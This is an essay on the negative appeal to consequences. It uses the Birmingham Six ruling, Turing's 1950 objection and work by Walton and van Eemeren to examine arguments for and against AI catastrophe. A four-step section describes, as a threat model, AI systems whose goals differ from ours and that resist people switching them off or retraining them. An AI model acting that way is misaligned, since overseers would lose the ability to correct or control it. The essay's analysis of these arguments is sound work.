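# The appeal to consequences in arguments against AI catastrophe

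## What it means to reject a claim for its consequences

A negative appeal to consequences is an argument that a claim is false because its truth, or people's belief in it, would have bad consequences. Logicians class it as an informal fallacy, usually called *argumentum ad consequentiam*, because something can be dreadful and also true. Someone could commit it by rejecting the claim that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity because they find the idea unbearable. Calling the argument a fallacy does not settle how often people make it, or whether an unwelcome conclusion can ever count against the reasons behind it. A famous English court ruling illustrates the argument and how hard it can be to show that someone has made it.

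### Lord Denning's "appalling vista"

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people and injured 161. By the following night the police had arrested six men, and soon afterwards they reported that all six had confessed. The men said that officers had beaten and threatened them. Lord Denning, one of the most senior judges in England, later described the case in the Court of Appeal's *Hunter and Others v Chief Constable of West Midlands* (1980). He called the confessions crucial because without them the police lacked the evidence even to charge the men. The trial judge spent eight days, without the jury present, considering whether the men had confessed freely. He remarked that one side was committing gross perjury, and he believed the police. The jury convicted the six men, and they received life sentences.

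From prison they sued the police over the alleged beatings. The police asked the Court of Appeal to stop the case, and in January 1980 Denning agreed. Some of his reasons were ordinary legal ones. The trial judge had already decided the point, the jury had probably taken the same view, and a new hearing would take weeks of court time on events several years old. But he also said that if the men won, it would mean the police were guilty of perjury, violence and threats, and the convictions were wrong. The Home Secretary would then have to recommend pardons or send the case back to the appeal judges. He called this "such an appalling vista" that every sensible person would want the actions to go no further. In *Beware of judges employing rhetoric*, the legal commentator Green (2023) reprints the passage at length and thinks disgust is the only decent response to it.

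Strictly speaking, Denning concluded that a lawsuit should stop, and consequences can bear on that kind of decision. He did not explicitly say that the police had told the truth. But the worst items on his list were not consequences of the lawsuit. Either officers had beaten the men in 1974 and lied about it in 1975, or they had not, and stopping the case could only keep a court from finding out which. At least one legal digest, *McIlkenny v Chief Constable of the West Midlands*, summarises the ruling as if it had been about the facts: the allegations "were so serious they could not be believed".

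The Court of Appeal quashed all six convictions as unsafe and unsatisfactory on 14 March 1991, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC, 2023), which Parliament created after this and similar cases. Appeals in 1976 and 1988 had failed. By 1991 there was fresh evidence against the confessions, the forensic tests and the integrity of the police, according to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Paddy Hill*, an entry in a university database of wrongful convictions. *LAW REPORT / Fair trial of officers not possible* (Tan, 1993) explains that part of this evidence came from a new way of examining documents, which showed anomalies in notes that officers had supposedly made while interviewing one of the six. An appeal judge said that police on the case had lied, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Britain Frees 6 Wrongly Held for 16 Years* (1991). Prosecutors charged three officers with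 conspiracy, but a judge halted their trial in 1993, ruling that publicity and delay had made a fair trial impossible, so no jury decided whether they were guilty.

The same newspaper quoted John Wadham, of the National Council for Civil Liberties, who blamed the appeal judges' delay on an "inability to believe" that corruption on this scale could exist among the police. If Wadham was right, the vista that persuaded one judge to stop a lawsuit also shaped what several judges thought had happened.

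### One premise apart

Denning's passage, read as an argument about who had lied, has the form in the left column below. The right column shows modus tollens, a basic valid form of inference. P and Q stand for any two statements.

| | Negative appeal to consequences | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | If P, then Q. | If P, then Q. |
| Second premise | Q is undesirable. | Q is false. |
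| Conclusion | So P is false. | So P is false. |

Modus tollens infers that P is false from two premises: if P is true then Q is true, and Q is false. It is valid because if P were true, Q would be true as well, which contradicts the second premise. If the second premise is only that Q is undesirable, there is no contradiction, because Q can be both undesirable and true, and P can be true along with it. A patient who reasons "if the test is right I have cancer, and that would be terrible, so the test is wrong" has given no reason to doubt the test's accuracy.

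Adding the premise "if Q is undesirable, then Q is false" makes the argument valid, but the argument then depends on whether that premise is true. As a general rule the premise is absurd, since undesirable things happen every day. Someone might be able to support it in a particular case, but only with facts about the case, not with how much anyone dislikes Q.

In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) use two invented arguments to show how closely an appeal to consequences can resemble a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it implies something false or contradictory. The first argument is that evolutionism cannot be right because it would make us descendants of the apes, and that is a horrible idea. The second is that evolutionism cannot be right because it would make us descendants of the apes, and genetic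 research shows that we are not. The second argument is a reductio, and its reasoning is valid. As van Eemeren and Garssen point out, its last premise is untrue, so it still fails, but a geneticist can check that premise. The first fails because whether the idea is horrible has no bearing on human ancestry.

The two are easy to confuse in ordinary speech because many words can mean either "false" or "intolerable". Van Eemeren and Garssen give "absurd" as an example. A speaker who calls a consequence absurd may mean that it contradicts known facts, or only that nobody could bear it, and a charitable listener will assume the first. "Unthinkable" and "unacceptable" are ambiguous in the same way. In experiments, participants judged the fallacy very unreasonable when the cases were clear-cut, without such ambiguous wording. So someone who makes the argument in earnest will probably not use the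 bare form in the left-hand column.

David Hume drew the same distinction in the eighteenth century. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, he wrote that an opinion that leads to absurdities is certainly false, but that an opinion is not certainly false "because it is of dangerous consequence". He was defending the view that human actions have causes as regular as those of physical events, which his opponents said would ruin religion and morality. Hume thought that this kind of argument only made an opponent odious and that philosophers should give it up. He still answered it, arguing that morality depends on his view because we blame people for actions only when the actions come from something lasting in their character. A few pages later he states an objection of the mixed kind. If God is the first cause of every act, then either no act is criminal or God shares the guilt. The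 objection calls both results "absurd and impious" and concludes that the doctrine is false. The doctrine would be false if the results were absurd, but their being impious would refute it only if one already knew that nothing impious can be true.

There is a positive form too, which is close to wishful thinking: if P then Q, Q is desirable, so P is true.

### Turing's "heads in the sand" objection

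Thirty years before Denning's judgment, the mathematician Alan Turing described the negative form in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the philosophy journal *Mind* (Turing, 1950). He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator puts written questions to a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He then considered opposing views. The second, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so".

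Turing did not find the argument "sufficiently substantial to require refutation", and he suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He said more about why people find it attractive. He thought that people seldom state it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. We would like it best if we were *necessarily* superior, since then nobody could take our place. He expected intellectuals to be the most affected because they value thinking most highly. He also remarked that people who raise mathematical objections to thinking machines would mostly accept his test as a basis for discussion, while people who hold this objection or the theological one would probably not care about any criteria. Indifference to any test is therefore a fair sign of the fallacy in practice.

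Turing was asking whether machines can think. The dreadful consequence he had in mind was the loss of humanity's "commanding position", and he does not discuss extinction in this part of his paper. He also did not suppose that dismissing a bad objection showed that machines would think. He went on to give long, reasoned answers to objections based on mathematical limits, consciousness, and Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing engine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

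Later writers have used Turing's label more freely. Wapniarski and Łupkowski (2024), in *Rational or emotional?*, read the objection as an appeal to emotion. They treat the debate of 2016 to 2018 over self-driving cars as an extended version of it, driven by feeling and therefore impossible to resolve. This stretches the label too far, because much of that debate was about what a car should do when it cannot avoid an accident, and good and bad results are what people should discuss when deciding how to act. Turing made the accusation against people who denied that machines could be powerful, but Wapniarski and Łupkowski make it against people who worry about what machines will do, so it can be used against either side.

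### The case for AI catastrophe in four steps

AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control, caused by AI. People who warn of it usually reason in four steps:

1. People build very capable AI systems.
2. The goals of those systems differ from ours.
3. The systems can resist correction, so that people who notice the problem are unable to switch them off or retrain them.
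4. The result is irreversible.

A critic can reject any of the four steps without considering how unpleasant the conclusion is. One critic may hold that such capable systems are a very long way off, another that ordinary training will give them goals close enough to ours, and a third that people will always control the electricity supply. Evidence can count for or against each of these claims. A critic making the negative appeal to consequences would instead reason that if all four steps hold, humanity loses its future, and that because this would be unbearable, at least one step must be wrong. Showing that this reasoning is fallacious removes one bad argument against the four steps but does not provide an argument for any of them.

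### Probability, badness and the effects of belief

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from mixing up how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, and what happens when people believe it will occur.

The usual measure of probability is credence, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person's credences must be consistent with one another. Someone who gives each of the four steps a credence of 0.5, assuming the steps before it hold, must give all four together 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Someone who gives each step 0.9 must give all four about 0.66. Neither calculation depends on how terrible the fourth step would be, so these two people could agree that extinction is the worst thing that could happen and still differ about tenfold on its probability.

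The Birmingham case contains a remark of each kind. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of debates, an MP reminded the House of Commons in May 1991 that the trial judge had said in 1975 that if the six were telling the truth, the police had joined in one of the greatest conspiracies in history. The judge's remark can be read as a point about probability, since a lie that many officers must keep up is, other things being equal, less likely than a lie that needs only one. That consideration was relevant even though it pointed to the wrong answer. The same MP said the appeal court had heard of fourteen officers who had lied or given unreliable evidence. Denning's vista was a point about how bad it would be if the six were telling the truth, which gave a court good reason to care about the answer but didn't make either answer more likely.

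How bad an outcome would be matters a great deal when deciding what to do about it, but does not make the outcome any less likely. A householder insures against a fire with odds of one in a thousand because it would be ruinous, but would not bother to insure a cup against breaking at the same odds.

The effects of belief are the easiest of the three to overlook because the standard statement of the fallacy obscures them. The reference site Fallacy Files writes the negative form as "(Belief in) p leads to bad consequences", which covers both arguments about the consequences of p and arguments about the consequences of believing p. Van Eemeren and Garssen quote an alternative doctor who called it untruthful to describe cancer as mainly uncontrolled cell growth, on the ground that this robs patients of confidence in their power to heal themselves. The harm he feared came from patients hearing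 the theory, whether or not it was true. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI catastrophe is likely might frighten people, lead a government to restrict research, or make engineers more careful, even if no catastrophe was ever in prospect. Turing thought that publishing unproved ideas about machines could do no harm as long as writers made clear which statements were proved facts and which were conjectures.

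Disbelief also has effects, which people who want to protect an institution tend not to count. On the day the court freed the six, the MP Clare Short told the Commons that the real bombers had gone "scot-free" because the system would not face its error (Hansard, 1991). The Birmingham case is a poor guide to arguments about the future in one respect. Beliefs held in 1980 could not change what officers had done in 1974, whereas people who believe a forecast can act on it and may thereby make it false.

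## When pointing to bad consequences is a sound argument

Anyone deciding what to do has to consider the results, so arguing from bad consequences is often sensible. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. This is a pragmatic argument, which supports or opposes an action because of its good or bad results. It can sound much like the negative appeal to consequences, but the doctor concludes that the patient should change a habit, whereas someone who commits the fallacy concludes that a claim is false.

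### Walton's scheme

The salt example comes from an argumentation theorist at the University of Windsor in Canada, Douglas Walton (2009), in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*. His scheme for the argument from negative consequences, slightly reworded, has one premise and one conclusion:

- Premise: If someone does A, bad consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: Nobody should do A.

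A has to be something that a person or a government can do or refrain from doing. The conclusion is provisional, and Walton lists three critical questions that can unsettle it:

1. How likely are the consequences?
2. What evidence is there that they would follow?
3. Are there consequences of the opposite value that ought to count as well?

Walton quotes an example from Aristotle that shows why the third question is needed. One argument is that education makes people envied, so we should not be educated, and another is that it makes people wise, so we should. Each argument fits a scheme for arguing from consequences, but we have to consider both to decide whether we should be educated.

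An argument that does badly on these questions is weak, but not necessarily a fallacy. Walton's example is the advice to stop drinking "unless you want to die young like your father". If the father died of something else, or drank far more than his son does, the advice rests on a poor premise, but it still gives the son a relevant reason to stop.

Suppose a minister argues against pausing AI research because a pause would delay new medicines. Critics can ask how long the delay would be and how anyone knows. They can also ask what good the pause would do. Its supporters expect the main benefit to be a lower risk of AI catastrophe, so the minister needs some estimate of that risk before weighing it against the medicines. That estimate has to rest on other evidence, because the value of the medicines doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

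### The Mexican War example

Walton's main example of the argument going wrong comes from a 1964 logic textbook by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A speaker says the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War of 1846 to 1848. The speaker adds that questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies by promoting defeatism.

Rescher classed this as a fallacy of relevance. Walton agrees, but also tries to explain why people fall for it. He separates the conclusion the speaker is supposed to prove (A), that the United States had justice on its side, from a similar one (A+), that people should not question this in public. The speaker's reasons don't support A, because public morale has no bearing on who started the war or which territory belonged to whom. They do give some support to A+, particularly if the country is at war again. A listener convinced by the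 case for A+ may come away believing A as well.

According to Walton, people miss the switch because the conversation has changed from one kind to another. In what he calls a persuasion dialogue, one person asserts something, another doubts it, and the first has to supply the evidence. In a deliberation, the participants start from a question about what to do, such as where to go for dinner, and compare proposals until they settle on one. Reasons of prudence belong in a deliberation. The speaker in Rescher's example has made a historical claim and owes evidence for it, but instead gives a reason for dropping the subject.

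Moving between kinds of conversation can be proper. Legislators debating whether to build a dam may stop to ask engineers what it would cost and how it would affect the environment, then return to the debate better informed. Walton objects only when the new conversation interferes with the old one. He gives the example of an obviously bad courtroom argument, that the defendant should be found guilty because there will be riots if the jury acquits him. The danger of riots might be a good reason to hold the trial in another town or on another date, but it is not evidence that the defendant committed the crime.

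The same distinction applies to complaints about books and films. Critics have said that *A Clockwork Orange* promotes violence. Walton says that if they are right, that might justify restricting who can see it, but it would not show that the film is bad art.

His account has a practical weakness, which he acknowledges. We can call the Mexican War argument a fallacy only if we know that the speaker was supposed to be discussing history, and the only sign of this in Rescher's two sentences is that the first is an assertion. The same words might have been reasonable as advice to a newspaper editor in wartime. Anyone who alleges the fallacy therefore has to show from the text which question the speaker had set out to answer. This can be difficult in public arguments about AI, because an opinion piece can legitimately move within a paragraph from whether a danger exists to what a government should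 do about it.

Walton's later paper *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (2010) connects fallacies with mental shortcuts that usually serve people well. One such shortcut is to avoid doing anything that would lead to a fearful consequence. This rule about actions is useful when there is no time to think. It keeps people from walking on thin ice, for example. It would be natural for people to carry the habit over to beliefs and back away from a frightening claim as they would from a frightening act. Walton does not test this, and he discusses the shortcut in connection with appeals to fear, not denials of fact. But the habit would not work the same way for beliefs, because refusing to believe that the ice is thin does not keep a person from falling through it.

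### Two disguises

*Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2005) examines how people judge fallacies, using short dialogues that contain both fallacious and legitimate appeals to consequences. In one, a speaker thinks it very unlikely that the sun will ever burn up, because life on earth would then be impossible. This is fallacious because how much we value life on earth has no bearing on how long the sun will last. In another, a speaker says that schools should never computerise teaching completely, because students need to develop social contacts. That appeal is legitimate because it concerns a policy, which people can reject for its effects.

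Hardly anyone would fall for the argument about the sun. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe two ways a speaker can make the same mistake harder to notice, and they found that people judged a disguised version less harshly than an open one.

The fallacy can look like a pragmatic argument when it uses phrases such as "should not be seen as" or "should not be regarded as". In one example dialogue, Sanne and another person discuss whether men are more rational than women. Sanne says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because this would give men an unintended advantage when they apply for jobs and promotions. She could mean that men are not more rational, or that we ought not to think of them as more rational. Her reason supports only the second claim, but the discussion was about the first. Charitable listeners will tend to hear the second, and may not notice that the original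 question is still open.

Someone might argue, "AI should not be seen as a threat to human survival, because young people who see it that way will lose all hope for the future." If the speaker means that teachers and journalists should be careful how they talk to the young, the argument is relevant and may be a good one. If the speaker means that AI does not threaten human survival, the despair of the young is no evidence for that claim. Replacing "should not be seen as" with "is not" makes the flaw plain: "AI is not a threat to human survival, because young people would lose hope." People who fear AI can use the same ambiguous wording. "AI should be seen as a threat to human survival, because otherwise governments will do nothing" gives a reason to warn people but no evidence that the threat is real.

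The other disguise passes the fallacy off as a reductio ad absurdum by exploiting the ambiguity of "absurd". Van Eemeren and Garssen note in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (2023) that speakers sometimes choose an ambiguous word to hide the fallacy from listeners.

Someone might argue, "If these warnings were right, a few companies would be risking the life of everyone on earth, and governments would be letting them. That is absurd. So the warnings are wrong." If "absurd" means untrue, the speaker is claiming that companies would not take such a risk or that governments would step in. Anyone can test that claim against how companies and governments have behaved before, and if it is correct, the conclusion follows. If "absurd" means awful, the speaker may be right about that, but the warnings could still be correct. To find out which is meant, we can ask the speaker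 what makes the result absurd. If they explain how regulators work, we can check what they say. If they describe how monstrous the situation would be, they are only repeating that it is unwelcome.

### From a rejected remedy back to its premises

In real disputes the unwelcome conclusion is often a policy. Someone who warns of AI catastrophe may go on to argue for stopping AI development, and a critic who cannot accept that may come to doubt the warning. Whether the critic is entitled to do so depends on which premises led to the policy. Take this argument:

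- F (fact): AI catastrophe is likely if development continues.
- V (value): Preventing AI catastrophe outweighs the other goods at stake.
- M (means): A halt to AI development would prevent it.
- Conclusion: We ought to halt AI development.

The argument closely follows a pattern that Walton calls value-based practical reasoning, in which someone has a goal, their values support it, and an action would achieve it. Suppose that a halt is unacceptable, meaning that we ought not to do it. If the three premises together imply that we ought to halt, then by modus tollens at least one of them must be false. Logic alone does not determine which premise to give up, and it could be F.

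The reasons someone might find a halt unacceptable show why it should not be F. One critic says that a halt would sacrifice too much in medicines, prosperity and freedom. This is an objection to V, because it implies that those goods are worth more than V allows. Another says that a halt would fail, because some countries would carry on in secret or because no government could enforce it. This is an objection to M. Neither objection is about what AI systems are likely to do if development continues.

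A little arithmetic makes the same point. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if development continues and *q* the probability after a halt. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of a halt, in the same units. On a simple expected-value view, a halt is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

F is about *p*, M is about how far *q* falls below *p*, and V is about the size of *L* compared with *C*. In an invented example where *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.1 and *L* is 1,000, the expected benefit of a halt is (0.6 − 0.1) × 1,000, or 500. A halt is then worthwhile if it costs 200 but not if it costs 700. If other countries would carry on regardless, so that *q* is also 0.6, the benefit is zero and a halt is pointless at any cost. The probability of catastrophe without a halt is 0.6 in all these cases.

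A third reason a halt could be a bad idea is that *p* is low. If *p* is only 0.11 and *q* is 0.1, the benefit is 10, and even the cheaper halt is not worth it. But a critic can't use the claim that a halt is unacceptable as evidence that *p* may be low, because whether a halt is unacceptable depends partly on *p*.

One can ask the critic whether a halt would still be unacceptable if catastrophe were likely. If it would, the critic's rejection of a halt holds whether or not catastrophe is likely, so it is no evidence on that question, and the fault must lie elsewhere in the argument. If it would not, the rejection already depends on thinking catastrophe unlikely. Using it as a reason to think catastrophe unlikely would be circular, so the critic needs separate evidence.

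A person's opinion about what to do can sometimes be evidence about the facts, but only because of what that person knows. If an engineer who has inspected a dam and cares about the people living below it says they don't need to evacuate, it is reasonable to infer that the dam is sound. A villager's objection that evacuating would be miserable is not evidence that the dam is sound.

A critic can also reject the argument for a halt while accepting that catastrophe is likely (F), that preventing it matters most (V) and that a halt would prevent it (M). Walton's critical questions for practical reasoning include whether another action would achieve the same goal, and which action would do so most efficiently. For example, the critic could prefer compulsory safety testing if it would work as well as a halt and have fewer drawbacks. The three premises therefore imply that we ought to halt only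 if we add a fourth, that no better means is available. Someone who finds a halt unacceptable has good reason to examine that fourth premise closely.

### Why an unacceptable verdict can count against a moral principle

Disliking where an argument leads can be evidence against V, though it is no evidence about the facts, because V is a moral principle. Philosophers commonly test moral principles by asking what they imply we should do. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong may also be sure that it would be right to lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. These beliefs can't both be right, and most people would give up the principle.

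Reflective equilibrium, as John Rawls named it, is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with moral judgments, looks for principles that would account for them, and adjusts each to the other until they agree. When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, the person may revise the principle or "bite the bullet", keeping an appealing principle and changing their mind about the case. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other sciences.

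Rawls wanted to count only considered judgments, meaning those made by someone who is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset at the time, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer.

Read strictly, V puts preventing AI catastrophe above every other good, so it would allow a government to imprison all AI researchers without trial if that reduced the risk even slightly. Anyone who thinks this over calmly and judges it wrong has a reason to weaken V, perhaps by placing survival above profit and convenience but not above every right. Rawls thought a person's principles represent their moral outlook, so a clash with their firmest moral judgments suggests that the principles represent it badly. Weakening V does not affect F, which is a forecast about machines and the people who build them. F does not represent anyone's moral outlook, so a moral judgment cannot show that it is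 mistaken.

Philosophers disagree about how much a repugnant verdict should count, even against a principle. The best-known case concerns the ethics of population size. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger possible population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Some theories of population ethics imply this, and avoiding it became a central goal of the field.

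Twenty-nine philosophers and economists later signed a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), which holds that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. They disagree about why, but one reason they offer is that our intuitions about the case may be unreliable. People cannot easily grasp very large numbers, or see that many small amounts of value might add up to a great deal. They may unconsciously imagine themselves as members of the two populations and prefer the one in which they would live better. They may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is slightly good. Parfit himself came to think that he had been mistaken, and that philosophers cannot reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". The signatories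 take no position on whether avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is desirable, so their statement leaves room for the view that a repugnant result counts against a theory without being enough to refute it.

Experimental evidence also suggests that moral verdicts vary for irrelevant reasons. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Peter Singer has argued that some of our strongest reactions are left over from evolution. People recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill others, but are less troubled by diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a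 very long time, whereas killing by trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He thinks that difference has no moral importance.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that their method can accommodate evidence of bias. A person can treat it as one more theory to consider, and discount the judgments it casts doubt on. Singer objects that a method able to absorb every criticism of itself is close to empty. In practice, though, both sides accept that a person should trust a verdict less after learning that something irrelevant produced it.

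Verdicts about halting AI are open to doubt on these grounds. An executive whose fortune depends on AI stands to lose by a halt, and someone terrified of extinction cannot judge calmly, so neither meets Rawls's conditions. V also concerns billions of lives, and intuition is least dependable with numbers that large. A sense that a halt would be intolerable is therefore some evidence against a strict reading of V, though not strong evidence, and it is weaker still if the person has a stake in the answer.

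### The argument from fallacy

People who notice a negative appeal to consequences may then commit the argument from fallacy, which infers that a claim is false because someone has given a fallacious argument for it. Suppose a critic says that AI catastrophe will not happen because it would be too terrible. An opponent who correctly points out the fallacy, but concludes from it that catastrophe is likely, has reasoned no better than the critic. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, as when someone argues that the Moon will not crash into the Earth tonight because that would be terrible.

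Someone who discards a bad argument should return to the credence their other evidence supports. Suppose a person's evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in AI catastrophe, but they have lowered it to 0.02 because they dread the idea. When they recognise the mistake, they should go back to 0.1, and the mistake gives them no reason to go higher. If their evidence had supported only 0.01, they should lower their credence from 0.02 to 0.01.

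## An improbable conclusion as evidence against its premises

Modus tollens needs a false conclusion, and nobody can yet say whether AI catastrophe will happen. A weaker form of the inference requires only that the conclusion be improbable. If a weather theory implies that it will snow in Cairo next July, anyone who is confident that it won't should doubt the theory, whether or not the snow would be welcome.

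### The same numbers read in two directions

Let T be a theory about advanced AI, for instance that ordinary training gives very capable systems goals that nobody intended and nobody can correct. Someone judges that catastrophe has a 50% chance if T is true and a 1% chance if it is not. If *t* is their credence in T, their credence in catastrophe has to be

0.5*t* + 0.01(1 − *t*) = 0.01 + 0.49*t*.

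A critic may have grounds, independent of any opinion about T, for putting the probability of catastrophe at 2% or less. Then *t* can be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.49, or about 2%. This gives the critic a reason to reject T without looking at how anyone trains AI. A defender of T may instead point to experiments that support a credence of 40% in it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.4, or about 21%.

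Both people use the same equation, and neither makes a logical mistake. They disagree about which credence has better support, the critic's 2% for catastrophe or the defender's 40% for T. The equation has no term for how bad a catastrophe would be.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a famous argument like the critic's. Sceptics had offered premises implying that nobody can know there is a world outside the mind. Moore held up his hands and said he knew they were there. He was more certain of that than of any of the sceptics' premises, so he rejected a premise. But Moore could see his hands, whereas the critic's 2% is about the future and needs a defence.

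If the critic arrived at the 2% before the experiments, it is not a limit, because the results may raise it. At a credence of about 2% in T, the odds against T are 48 to 1. Results that are 32 times as likely if T is true as if it is false change those odds to 48 to 32. This raises the credence in T to 40% and the probability of catastrophe to 21%. A critic who still says 2% after seeing the results needs to explain why they are weaker evidence than they look, or produce further evidence on the other side.

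The critic could also accept 40% for T and dispute the 50%. To keep the probability of catastrophe at 2%, they would have to hold that T leads to catastrophe only about 3.5% of the time. That might be right, perhaps because people would notice the faulty goals and stop using the systems, but this claim about what people would do needs its own evidence.

Real forecasts have the same structure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' estimates of the chance that an AI-related disaster kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Such a disaster could fall well short of extinction, and the two medians need not match any one person's views.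 But someone who accepted both figures and considered only these two scenarios could put the overall risk at 3% only by giving rapid progress a one-in-eight chance. If they thought the two scenarios equally likely, they would have to accept 6%. By 2030 they will be able to see which kind of progress occurred.

### The "ridiculous" argument

Some sceptics say openly that they thought AI catastrophe unlikely before considering the arguments for it. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, begins from "a very low prior". It sorts the arguments into long lists of mostly unsupported claims and vague warnings that powerful systems are unpredictable. If that description is fair, the arguments should not change anyone's credence much, so the sceptic's final credence is mostly the prior, and the sceptic has to explain where that prior came from.

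For many people, doubt about AI catastrophe probably comes from a feeling that the whole idea is ridiculous. The 2023 LessWrong post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) tries to give reasons for this feeling. In it, an imaginary sceptic called Bob listens to Alice, who warns of catastrophe.

Bob's main reason is economic growth. Over about 12,000 years people have produced more and more of what they want, through every kind of disaster, and Bob expects this to continue. The post's author admits in a footnote that the curve that fits this growth is a power of the number of years remaining until 2047, so it has no sensible value from that year on. The curve therefore can't show that the second half of the century will be safe. A commenter adds that the graph of this growth shows only that the future will contain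 many things somebody made on purpose, and machines could make them with no humans left.

Bob needs the growth trend because the post has him start from the gloomy assumption that the vast majority of possible futures are arrangements of matter with no humans in them. This assumption is as doubtful as the trend. *MIRI's “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* finds a similar mistake in an argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In its example, someone guesses how many children a new acquaintance has. They reason that the answer is a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and that almost all such numbers are above a million, so the acquaintance probably has more than a million children. This reasoning replaces what we know about people with a much vaguer description. Counting arrangements of matter has the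 same fault, because it ignores that people choose which machines to build.

Bob also distrusts clever theories, because even good ones often fail. In a comment, the author applies this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the view that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky's model implies a risk of about 99%. The author gives the model only a 20% chance of being right, but adds 40% for catastrophe from other causes, for a total of about 60%. So the author thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance if the model is wrong, compared with 1% in the example with T. Doubting one theory of catastrophe leads to a low credence in catastrophe only if one already has grounds to think AI is safe when the theory is wrong.

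The argument about science fiction is more ingenious. Suppose there are 100 ideas about the future, 20 sound and 80 unsound, and films use half of each kind. Bob hears of every sound idea and every idea in a film, but no others. Of the 60 ideas he hears of, the 10 that are not in films are all sound, while only 10 of the 50 in films are. So among the ideas Bob knows, those in films are less likely to be sound. But 10 out of 50 is 20%, the same proportion as among all 100 ideas. An idea's appearance in a film is therefore a reason for Bob not to count having heard of it in its favor, but not a reason to rate it below an idea picked at random. If he learns that he would have heard of the idea from researchers anyway, he no longer has a reason to discount having heard of it.

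The author thinks the case for existential risk outweighs the "ridiculous" argument, or at least balances it. Some commenters thought that rules of thumb like Bob's are useful for deciding whether to look into a subject, but that someone who has looked into it should rely mostly on the arguments themselves. Another replied that Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism were probably strong too, but the trend continued and capitalism did not collapse.

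That reply is a good one against anyone who cannot tell a sound argument from a plausible one. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a blog post, argues that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. A reader in that position is right to stay near their prior, but one who can check the steps, or the experiments behind them, does not have that excuse.

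### Failed predictions of doom

Many past predictions of the end of the world have failed. Max TK's *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, concedes that this record is a legitimate reason for doubt but calls it weak. One reply it suggests is that if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this its main point, arguing that we are bound to underestimate the danger because we could only ever find ourselves in a world that had survived.

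The objection comes from work by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the part of the past that nobody could have lived to observe. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. Thomas considers events, such as large asteroid impacts, that each have a 10% chance of permanently ending life. A short calculation shows why the shadow drops out. Let λ be the number of such events to expect over the Earth's history. The probability that exactly *n* of them occur and life survives them all is

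(e^(−λ) × λ^*n* ÷ *n*!) × 0.9^*n*.

The part in brackets is the Poisson formula, the standard way to calculate how often rare, independent events occur. The last part, the chance of surviving *n* of them, does not contain λ, so it cancels when we compare two rates. If geologists find three such impacts, that finding is about two and a half times as likely under a true rate of three as under a true rate of six. The ratio would be the same if the impacts had been harmless.

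The objection is right that planets with survivors on them have, on average, had fewer impacts than the true rate would suggest. Someone who found three impacts and corrected only for this would estimate a true rate of about 3.3. But a high rate also makes survival less likely, so our survival favours lower rates, and the estimate comes back to three. Even for an event that was certain to kill everyone, a long history without one is more likely if such events are rare.

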